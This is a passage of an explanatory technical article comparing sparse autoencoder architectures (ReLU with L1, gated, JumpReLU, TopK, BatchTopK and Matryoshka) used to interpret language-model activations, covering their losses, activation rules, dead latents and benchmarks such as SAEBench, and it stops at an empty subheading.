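# Comparing sparse autoencoder architectures: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka on multi-metric benchmarks

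## Sparse autoencoders and the difficulty of ranking them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation vector of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People train SAEs mostly on language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. They have proposed many SAE designs since 2023, several of which differ mainly in the rule for choosing which directions to use on a given input. These designs are hard to rank because nobody has a list of the directions an SAE should find.

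### The vector that an SAE takes apart

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream, so at any layer the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to one another only through this sum. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

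There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the vector to mean anything in particular because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The neurons inside a layer seem like better candidates for interpretation, but they also respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

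Their tentative explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more features (properties of the input, roughly) than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Overlap has a cost, since a measurement along one direction also picks up a bit of its neighbours. The cost stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once, and most features are absent from most tokens: hardly any text is in Arabic script, and hardly any is a DNA sequence. If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector $x$ is approximately

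$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. Most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token.

Recovering the right-hand side from the left means solving for more unknowns than there are known numbers. In their largest run, Bricken and colleagues looked for 131,072 directions in activations with only 512 dimensions (they used a layer's neurons rather than the residual stream). Even if we knew the directions, we would have to work out 131,072 strengths from 512 numbers, which in general has infinitely many solutions. The problem becomes solvable only if we assume that nearly all the strengths are zero.

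### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE attacks both halves of the problem together, learning the directions and a quick way to compute the strengths. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), collected activations from inside a language model, the residual stream among them, and trained an SAE on those samples, so that its weights became the dictionary of directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the benchmark behind much of the later comparison between designs, write the basic version as

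$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The first line is the encoder. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one latent, a unit in the SAE's hidden layer. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with that latent's row of $W_E$, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A negative bias therefore acts as a threshold that the dot product must exceed for the latent to fire. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a column of $W_D$, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then sums the results and adds a constant to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

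Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. The L1 penalty is used in place of the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient to train on. The decoder directions have to keep a fixed length during training, since otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder column, halving the penalty without changing its output. The L1 penalty also pushes down the activations of latents that should fire strongly, and some later designs exist largely to fix this.

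Dictionary width is the number of latents in an SAE, and L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser code. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 activates about half a percent of its latents per token on average.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the units of an SAE "latents" because it is an open question whether those units match the model's own features. The experimenter chooses the SAE's width, so width is not evidence of how many features the model has. The survey mentions a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million were live. The rest were dead latents, which never fire on the evaluation data.

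### Feature splitting

Changing a dictionary's width changes what its latents represent. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on the same small model and looked for latents that fire on base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. With 512 latents there was one, and it seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. They used the term "feature splitting" for the way one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one.

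The three latents in the middle dictionary puzzled the researchers at first. One fired mainly on letters within base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings on which it fired most strongly and found that they encoded ordinary text. The split between letters and digits also made sense, because the model's tokeniser merges adjacent digits into one token. A digit token is therefore rarely followed by another, and the latent for digits did much less to raise the probability of a digit coming next. All these distinctions seem to reflect real differences in how the model processes base64 text.

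Bricken and colleagues conjectured that this happens generally, because the model holds tight clusters of very specific features and a small dictionary can only represent each cluster by an average. But splitting might lower the training loss whether or not there is anything to split. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that supports this possibility. The data were points in 100 dimensions drawn from an equal mixture of two round Gaussian clouds, so there were exactly two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best possible dictionary of two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7 on the grid they tried. A wider dictionary's lower loss is therefore not evidence by itself that the extra latents correspond to anything in the model, although there is separate evidence for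 the base64 latents.

### Why reconstruction became the yardstick

Makelov and colleagues could tell that 1,000 latents was the wrong answer because they had made the data. Training a language model produces weights but no list of features, so there is nothing to check a learned dictionary against.

Bricken and colleagues searched early on for a single number that would show whether a sparse autoencoder was working, as held-out loss does in most machine learning. They considered an information-theoretic score that favours the dictionary minimising the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. The score didn't track their own judgement of which latents were interpretable. Runs with hundreds of active latents per token could beat much sparser runs on it by reconstructing more accurately. They wrote that they had found no satisfactory single metric, and they used a mixture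 of signals instead, including reading through latents by hand, reconstruction error, and toy models with known features.

Reading latents by hand is slow and somewhat subjective, so it is a poor way to compare dozens of SAEs. Reconstruction and sparsity are easy to measure and need no labels, so researchers instead compared designs by their reconstruction quality at each L0, a curve known as the sparsity-fidelity frontier. A new design counted as an improvement if its curve lay above the old one.

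There are two common ways to measure the fidelity half. One is the squared error, or equivalently the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. The other is loss recovered, which measures how much of the language model's predictive performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

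where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss at predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction swapped in, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. To take invented numbers, if the ordinary loss is 2.5, zeroing the activation raises it to 10.5, and the reconstruction gives 2.9, then the SAE has recovered 7.6 of a possible 8 points, or 95%.

The two measures can disagree because squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, even if the model makes little use of that variation. Shi and colleagues describe a case study by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction on any token after the first barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output had two latents around that direction.

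### What a good reconstruction leaves open

An SAE needs to reconstruct activations to some degree. If its latents are easy to interpret but their sum looks nothing like the activation, they describe something other than the model. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE explains the model. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly while explaining nothing.

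Suppose every possible activation has its own latent, whose decoder direction points exactly at that activation. On any token, a single latent then fires and returns the right vector. A ReLU encoder can do this for a finite set of activations of equal length if each encoder row points at one activation, the bias is set so that only that activation gets above zero, and the row is scaled to return the correct length. The result is a lookup table, and going through its latents one by one would amount to rereading the training data. The latent that fires on a word in one French sentence has no connection with the latent that fires on a word in the next sentence, and nothing in the dictionary represents French.

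The L1 penalty doesn't rule out the lookup table either. Suppose an SAE reconstructs $x$ exactly, with decoder directions of length 1. By the triangle inequality, its latent activations must sum to at least the length of $x - b_D$. The lookup table uses one latent with exactly that activation, so no SAE that reconstructs perfectly can have a smaller L1 penalty or a lower training loss.

Real dictionaries are finite and can't become full lookup tables, but even at ordinary sizes an SAE can reconstruct activations much better than it recovers the underlying features. Shi and colleagues report a synthetic test with 3,200 known directions and dictionaries of 3,200 latents, enough to give each direction its own latent. Two popular designs reproduced about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. The synthetic features were independent of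 one another, unlike features in real text, so the figure doesn't carry over to language models. The test does show that good reconstruction isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found the features.

In language models, sparsity can also cause a problem called feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate wherever a more specific one has taken over its role. The sparsity-fidelity curve does not reveal this problem. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the curve is "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs, and note that small gains on it do not necessarily make the latents more useful.

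A suite of several metrics is meant to add tests that the lookup table would fail. One test checks whether the activation of a single latent separates product reviews that people have labelled positive from those labelled negative. Another deletes the few latents most associated with a concept and checks whether information about that concept disappears while everything else survives. The lookup table has no latent for positive reviews in general, so it would do no better than chance on the first test despite its perfect reconstruction. Such tests are much closer to what someone would want an SAE for, although they need labels, which exist for only a small number of concepts, and so they examine only a fraction of the latents in any dictionary.

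SAEBench combines such tests with the older ones and scores each SAE on eight metrics, which cover reconstruction, detection of known concepts, readability of latents and separation of one concept from another. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They kept the eight scores separate because merging them would require arbitrary weights.

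## How the architectures decide which latents fire

Almost every SAE in the comparison begins by computing one number for each latent,

$$z = W_E x + b_E$$

An activation rule sets most of the pre-activations (the entries of $z$) to zero, which gives the sparse vector $h$. Karvonen and colleagues group the designs in SAEBench by what each one changes. Gated SAEs change the structure of the encoder, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs change the activation rule, and p-annealing and Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss. The groups overlap somewhat, because a new activation rule usually needs a new training loss.

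### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The oldest of these designs, the ReLU SAE, applies the same rule in training and afterwards. Its L1 penalty makes the code sparse, but it also charges for the size of each activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate the resulting fault, known as shrinkage, with an SAE that has a single latent. Suppose the latent's correct activation is $a$ and its decoder direction has length 1. The loss is then

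$$(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$$

and its minimum is at $h = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation that should be 1 comes out as 0.5, one that should be 3 comes out as 2.5, and one that should be 0.4 disappears. Dropping the weak activation is what the penalty is for. The half point missing from each of the other two is pure error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in a trained SAE by finding the factor $\gamma$ that minimizes the squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. An SAE without shrinkage has $\gamma = 1$, and the single latent above, with $a = 1$, has $\gamma = 0.5$. They found that dividing by $\gamma$ after training isn't enough, because the penalty can also lead the SAE to learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling doesn't improve.

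Shrinkage has a second cause, which would remain even if the penalty caused none. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes still positive when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets the small positive values through, so the latent sometimes fires on tokens where the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder bias stops these false positives, but it also reduces every correct activation by the same amount. Because the bias sets both the firing threshold and the size of the output, no single value gets both right.

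Researchers at Anthropic made a smaller fix to the penalty in 2024. They multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, giving $\lambda \sum_i h_i \|d_i\|_2$, so the directions no longer need a fixed length. Shrinkage remains because the penalty still grows with the activations.

P-annealing keeps the ReLU but replaces the penalty with $\lambda \sum_i h_i^{\,p}$, where $p$ falls from 1 to 0.2 during training so that the penalty gets closer to a count of active latents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) starts at $p = 1$ because a low $p$ makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum.

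### Gated SAEs

The encoder of a ReLU SAE detects which latents are active and also estimates how active they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave each task its own path through the encoder:

$$h = \mathbb{1}\left[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\right] \odot \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{mag}}\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. The first is the gate, which has a 1 for every latent whose gate pre-activation is above zero and a 0 for the rest. The second holds the magnitudes, which come from an ordinary ReLU. Only the sign of a gate pre-activation affects the output, so a penalty on its size doesn't directly shrink the activations.

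Two separate encoder matrices would increase the SAE's parameters by half. To avoid this, the researchers made each latent's row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ a rescaled copy of its row of $W_{\text{gate}}$:

$$(W_{\text{mag}})_i = e^{r_i} \, (W_{\text{gate}})_i$$

With the weights tied like this, a gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than a ReLU SAE: the scale $r_i$ and a second bias. Tying also slightly improved performance in the gated SAE paper's tests.

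The gate is harder to train than to define. Its output is a step function, which is flat on both sides of the jump, so a penalty on that output would give the gate's weights no gradient. The loss uses the gate pre-activations $\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{gate}}$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(h)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\text{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

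The first term of the loss is the usual squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate pre-activations, which keeps most gates closed. The third prevents the penalty from closing gates that the reconstruction needs. It is the error the SAE would make if it used the positive gate pre-activations as latent activations, so lowering it requires the gates of useful latents to open. A frozen copy of the decoder computes this reconstruction so that the third term doesn't alter the real decoder. Otherwise, the real decoder would adapt partly to the gate's values, which the L1 penalty shrinks.

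On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated SAEs removed shrinkage at typical settings. Gated SAEs need a second pass through the decoder at each training step, which raises the step's compute by about 50%. Total training time usually rises by much less, because much of it is spent generating or loading the language model's activations. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave their ReLU baselines 50% more latents.

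Gated SAEs trained with the original loss also had dead latents, and training them well required resampling, which periodically re-initialises latents that have stopped firing. The same group later trained gated SAEs with the length-weighted L1 penalty and no longer needed resampling.

### From tied gates to JumpReLU

Once the weights are tied, the gated encoder turns out to have only one path. Take a single latent and let $q$ be the dot product of $x - b_D$ with its gate row. The gate opens when $q + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$, and the magnitude pre-activation is $z = e^{r} q + b_{\text{mag}}$. Solving the second equation for $q$ and substituting it into the first condition shows that the gate opens exactly when

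$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\text{gate}}$$

To take invented numbers, let $e^r = 2$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -1$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = 0.5$, so that $\theta = 2.5$. If $q = 1.2$, the gate opens and the magnitude is 2.9, which is above 2.5. If $q = 0.9$, the gate stays closed, and the magnitude of 2.3 is indeed below 2.5. The two paths together do the same as one encoder that leaves $z$ alone above the threshold and replaces it with zero below. (If $\theta$ comes out negative, the ReLU on the magnitude path takes over and the latent behaves like one in an ordinary ReLU SAE.)

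That function already had a name, JumpReLU, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues built their next design directly on it:

$$h_i = z_i \, H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

$H$ is the step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$, which the SAE learns along with its other parameters and keeps after training. So a JumpReLU SAE and a tied gated SAE can compute the same functions, and they differ mainly in how they are trained.

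The JumpReLU loss penalises the number of active latents itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_0$$

This means the penalty still determines whether a latent fires but no longer shrinks its activation. Repeating the single-latent calculation shows why. The loss is $a^2$ if the latent is off and $\lambda + (a-h)^2$ if it is on. The second expression is smallest at $h = a$, where it equals $\lambda$, so the best choice is $h = a$ if $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$ and $h = 0$ otherwise.

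The reason nobody simply trained on this loss from the start is that the thresholds get no gradient from it. If we nudge $\theta_i$ slightly, then on almost any given token the latent stays on or stays off exactly as before, and the loss doesn't change at all. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over all tokens does change smoothly, because a few tokens always lie right at the threshold and a nudge switches the latent on or off for them. They derived its gradient:

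$$\frac{\partial \, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i \, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens whose pre-activation equals the threshold. For those tokens, the expectation of $I_i$ is how much the squared error rises when the latent is switched off, and $\lambda$ is how much the penalty falls. If the error rises by less than the penalty falls, the gradient is negative and training raises the threshold. The threshold settles where the two amounts are equal.

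To estimate this from a batch, the method looks at the tokens in a narrow window around the threshold. In practice this means giving the training software made-up derivatives for the two functions that jump, a trick known as a straight-through estimator:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \to -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\, H(z-\theta) \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

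$K$ is a bump function. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a rectangle, equal to 1 for inputs between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere, and other common shapes gave similar results. The width $\varepsilon$ matters more. A window that is too narrow contains too few tokens and gives noisy estimates, and one that is too wide includes tokens too far from the threshold. They settled on 0.001, for activations scaled so that their mean square is 1. This window is so narrow that a rarely firing latent will probably have no token inside it in most batches, so its threshold gets a training signal only occasionally.

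The penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, which keep the code sparse. The encoder and decoder weights are therefore trained only to reduce the squared error. Training uses no auxiliary loss and only one pass through the decoder.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are more likely than gated SAEs to learn latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are usually harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE of width 131k, or at most about 80. But 80 such latents would account for at least 8 of the active latents on an average token, which is a fifth of the total when L0 is 40.

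The other inconvenience is that $\lambda$ sets L0 only indirectly. To get JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 near 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on the larger Gemma 2 2B. Finding such values requires training several SAEs and measuring their L0, and even then two SAEs in a comparison may differ in L0.

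### TopK and the problem of dead latents

TopK avoids the search for $\lambda$ by fixing the number of active latents in advance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted the rule from a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey and applied it to models as large as GPT-4. On each token the encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

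$$h = \text{TopK}\left(W_E (x - b_D)\right)$$

The main TopK loss is the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, with no sparsity penalty to shrink the activations. L0 is $k$ by construction, and the same selection rule applies after training. The code also applies a ReLU after the selection in case one of the $k$ largest values is negative, but this almost never happens at reasonable values of $k$.

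The weakness of the basic version is dead latents. A latent outside the top $k$ on a token has no effect on the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient. If it drops out of the top $k$ on every token, its weights stop improving. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died, which made the reconstruction substantially worse.

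They used two remedies. The first is to start training with each latent's encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder column. The second is an auxiliary loss, which gives the dead latents a task of their own. After the live latents have produced the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, there is some error left over, $e = x - \hat{x}$. The method selects the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses them, with the ordinary decoder, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

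$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

where $k_{\text{aux}}$ is usually 512 and $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. The dead latents now receive a gradient towards whatever the live ones are missing, and some of them become useful enough to enter the top $k$ again. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents were dead in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, which had 16 million latents.

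TopK is somewhat slower than a threshold because it needs a partial sort to find the $k$ largest of many thousands of activations, whereas a threshold can be applied to each latent separately. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained TopK SAEs as a baseline for JumpReLU, they switched to an approximate sort, which gave similar results much faster.

A more basic objection is that TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, even though some activations carry very little information. For instance, texts given to language models often start with a special marker, and the model's activation on that marker is much the same every time. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ still has to use 32 latents to describe that activation, and it can use only 32 on a token where 60 features are present.

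### BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues loosened the rule so that $k$ is only the average number of active latents per token. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK pools the pre-activations from all the tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. With their batch size of 4,096 and $k = 32$, it keeps 131,072 activations and doesn't restrict how they are spread over the tokens. As with TopK, the loss is the squared error plus the auxiliary term for dead latents.

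They counted the active latents on each token to check whether the number varied in a trained SAE. It ranged from one to more than 80 and was lowest on the markers at the start of the text.

Pooling makes each token's code depend on the other tokens that happen to be in the batch. This would be awkward for anyone using the SAE, since the same sentence could activate different latents on different occasions. So BatchTopK changes its rule after training. Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest activation that survived in each of a number of batches and average these values,

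$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{h_{ij} : h_{ij} > 0\}\right]$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of the batch $X$. From then on, a latent fires on a token if its pre-activation reaches $\theta$. The finished SAE is thus a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold. Its L0 on new text will be close to $k$, although nothing forces it to be exactly $k$.

Latents can also be pooled across layers instead of tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does this for transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing a vector. It ranks latents from all of a model's layers together, so some layers can use more latents than others. It keeps the auxiliary loss from TopK, except that dead latents are also selected from a single pool across layers.

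That auxiliary loss doesn't fully prevent dead latents. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents when L0 was as low as 15. Many of these latents did fire, but too rarely to do so within the window for counting as alive, which may mean that training had settled in a poor local minimum.

### The same two tokens under each rule

To see how the rules differ, suppose an SAE has four latents, with pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) on one token and (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0) on another. For simplicity, assume that these values are the correct strengths and that the four decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The squared error of each rule is then the sum of the squares of the values it sets to zero.

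| Rule | First token | Second token | Active latents | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 4 and 3 | 0 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.7 | 2.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 | 2.26 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.86 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 | 0.30 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.7 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 | 0.30 |

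The plain ReLU has no error but is hardly sparse. Lowering its bias by 0.7 leaves the same four latents active as BatchTopK but reduces each activation by 0.7. This shrinks the largest by less than a quarter and the smallest by seven-eighths.

TopK drops the first token's 0.9 and keeps the second token's 0.5, because each token gets exactly two latents. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight values, which are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. Both rules have an average L0 of 2, but BatchTopK's error is about a third as large. When the directions are perpendicular, BatchTopK's error is never larger than TopK's, because dropping the smallest values in the pool minimises the error for a fixed total number of active latents. In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so this is not guaranteed.

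Any shared JumpReLU threshold between 0.5 and 0.8, such as 0.7, gives the same result as BatchTopK. No shared threshold reproduces the TopK result, because it would have to zero out 0.9 and keep 0.5. JumpReLU thresholds can also differ between latents. If the third latent's threshold were 1.0, it would not fire on the first token, even though its pre-activation of 0.9 is larger than the 0.8 that makes the first latent fire on the second token. BatchTopK can't do this because it applies a single cut-off to all latents.

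The example also shows that, during training, the number of latents a token keeps depends on the other tokens in its batch. If the second token had shared its batch with an identical copy of itself, the four largest values would have been 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the token would have kept two latents instead of one. After training, the fixed threshold removes this dependence. If the threshold were estimated from the original batch alone, it would be 0.8, the smallest value that survived.

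### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE can use any of these activation rules. What it changes is the loss, which scores the reconstruction several times, each time with more of the dictionary. Number the latents from 1 to $M$ and choose a list of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$. For each size $m$, there is a reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents:

$$\hat{x}_m = b_D + \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i \, d_i$$

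The loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Each prefix of the dictionary has to work as a smaller SAE by itself, without help from the latents that come after it. Prefixes sit inside one another like Russian dolls, hence the name, which comes from earlier work by Kusupati and colleagues on embedding vectors whose first entries are usable alone.

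For the first token in the table, the BatchTopK activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0. Suppose the prefixes contain two and four latents. The full dictionary leaves out only the 0.2, for an error of 0.04. The prefix of two also leaves out the 0.9, so its error is 0.85 and the Matryoshka loss is 0.89. Reversing the order of the latents leaves the ordinary loss at 0.04, because the full dictionary still contains the same latents. But the first two latents now contribute only the 0.9, so the prefix error rises to 10.48 and the Matryoshka loss to 10.52. A Matryoshka SAE therefore has a lower loss when its most useful latents come first. Over a whole dataset, this favours general latents early in the dictionary and specific ones later. It also counteracts feature absorption, because a general latent is less likely to stay inactive when a specific one covers the same case.

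Noa Nabeshima and the team of Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda developed this design independently, and both published it in December 2024 under the same name. Nabeshima drew the prefix lengths at random during training, while the other three fixed them beforehand. Nabeshima, Bussmann and Nanda then worked with Adam Karvonen on *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which tests both versions. In its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, fixed prefixes scored slightly better.

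The fixed sizes there were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816, more than half of the dictionary, contribute to only one. Within each of the five groups these sizes create, the order of the latents doesn't matter, because they all contribute to the same reconstructions. Random prefixes have no such groups, since a prefix can end between any two latents.

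All the reconstructions share one pass through the encoder and the activation rule, which limits the extra computation. The decoder starts from the bias and adds the contribution of one group at a time, recording the error after each. With five prefixes, training took about 50% longer than for a standard SAE. The smaller prefixes don't have their own L0 targets, because BatchTopK selects activations from the entire dictionary and any number of them may fall in the first group.

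After training, a Matryoshka SAE works like any other SAE with the same activation rule and usually uses its full dictionary. If the rule is a threshold, one can also cut off the dictionary at the end of a prefix and run the smaller SAE alone, because whether a latent fires no longer depends on the other latents.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less accurately than BatchTopK SAEs because the nested loss also requires them to reconstruct from prefixes of the dictionary, which limits how well they can minimize the full dictionary's error. Dead latents also affected them more at low L0 in *SynthSAEBench*, although adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested prefixes reduced the number of dead latents and produced a better SAE.

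### Nesting with other rules, and Gemma Scope 2

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with two different activation rules in the same paper. For a toy problem with 20 latents, they used a plain ReLU, added an L1 penalty to the error of each prefix, and sampled ten prefixes per batch, always including the full dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, they used BatchTopK. SAEBench also uses BatchTopK for its Matryoshka SAEs, so the nested loss distinguishes these from its plain BatchTopK SAEs.

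A third combination, JumpReLU with Matryoshka nesting, is widely available in Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind released this suite of SAEs in 2025 for its Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, also used JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind (2024) chose because it makes it easier to balance detecting features against estimating their strength. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the new suite's models use JumpReLU, and their training included "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce feature absorption.

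The technical paper on the suite, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, concentrates on the JumpReLU part and mentions Matryoshka training only in passing, without listing the prefix sizes. It describes two changes that deal with the weaknesses of JumpReLU. One replaces the penalty on L0 with a penalty on the distance from a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \, \frac{2}{L_0^\star} \left(\|h\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

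This lets the experimenter choose the approximate L0 beforehand, as one chooses $k$ for BatchTopK, instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. The other change adds a penalty on latents that fire very often. The straight-through estimator makes this possible, because a latent's firing frequency is the average of its step function over a batch, and the estimator already supplies a gradient for the step function. With a strong version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

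*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which relies heavily on the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, describes them inconsistently. The text calls them JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss, which agrees with Google DeepMind's account, but a table labels them "Matryoshka BatchTopK JumpReLU". Google DeepMind doesn't mention BatchTopK in describing how it trained them, so the label is probably a slip. The distinction matters when comparing results, because the Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench were trained with a BatchTopK budget and ended up with one shared threshold, while those in Gemma Scope 2 learned a separate threshold for each latent.

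## Training on equal terms and the reconstruction ranking

Each paper that introduced one of these designs also compared it with older ones, and the new design usually did better. Those results can't reliably be combined into one ranking because the papers measured different things under different conditions. Shi and colleagues point out that even the gated and TopK papers, which appeared within a couple of months of each other in 2024, differ in how they matched dictionary widths, measured fidelity and handled dead latents. SAEBench avoids most of these problems because its creators trained all the designs on the same data.

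### What the original papers compared

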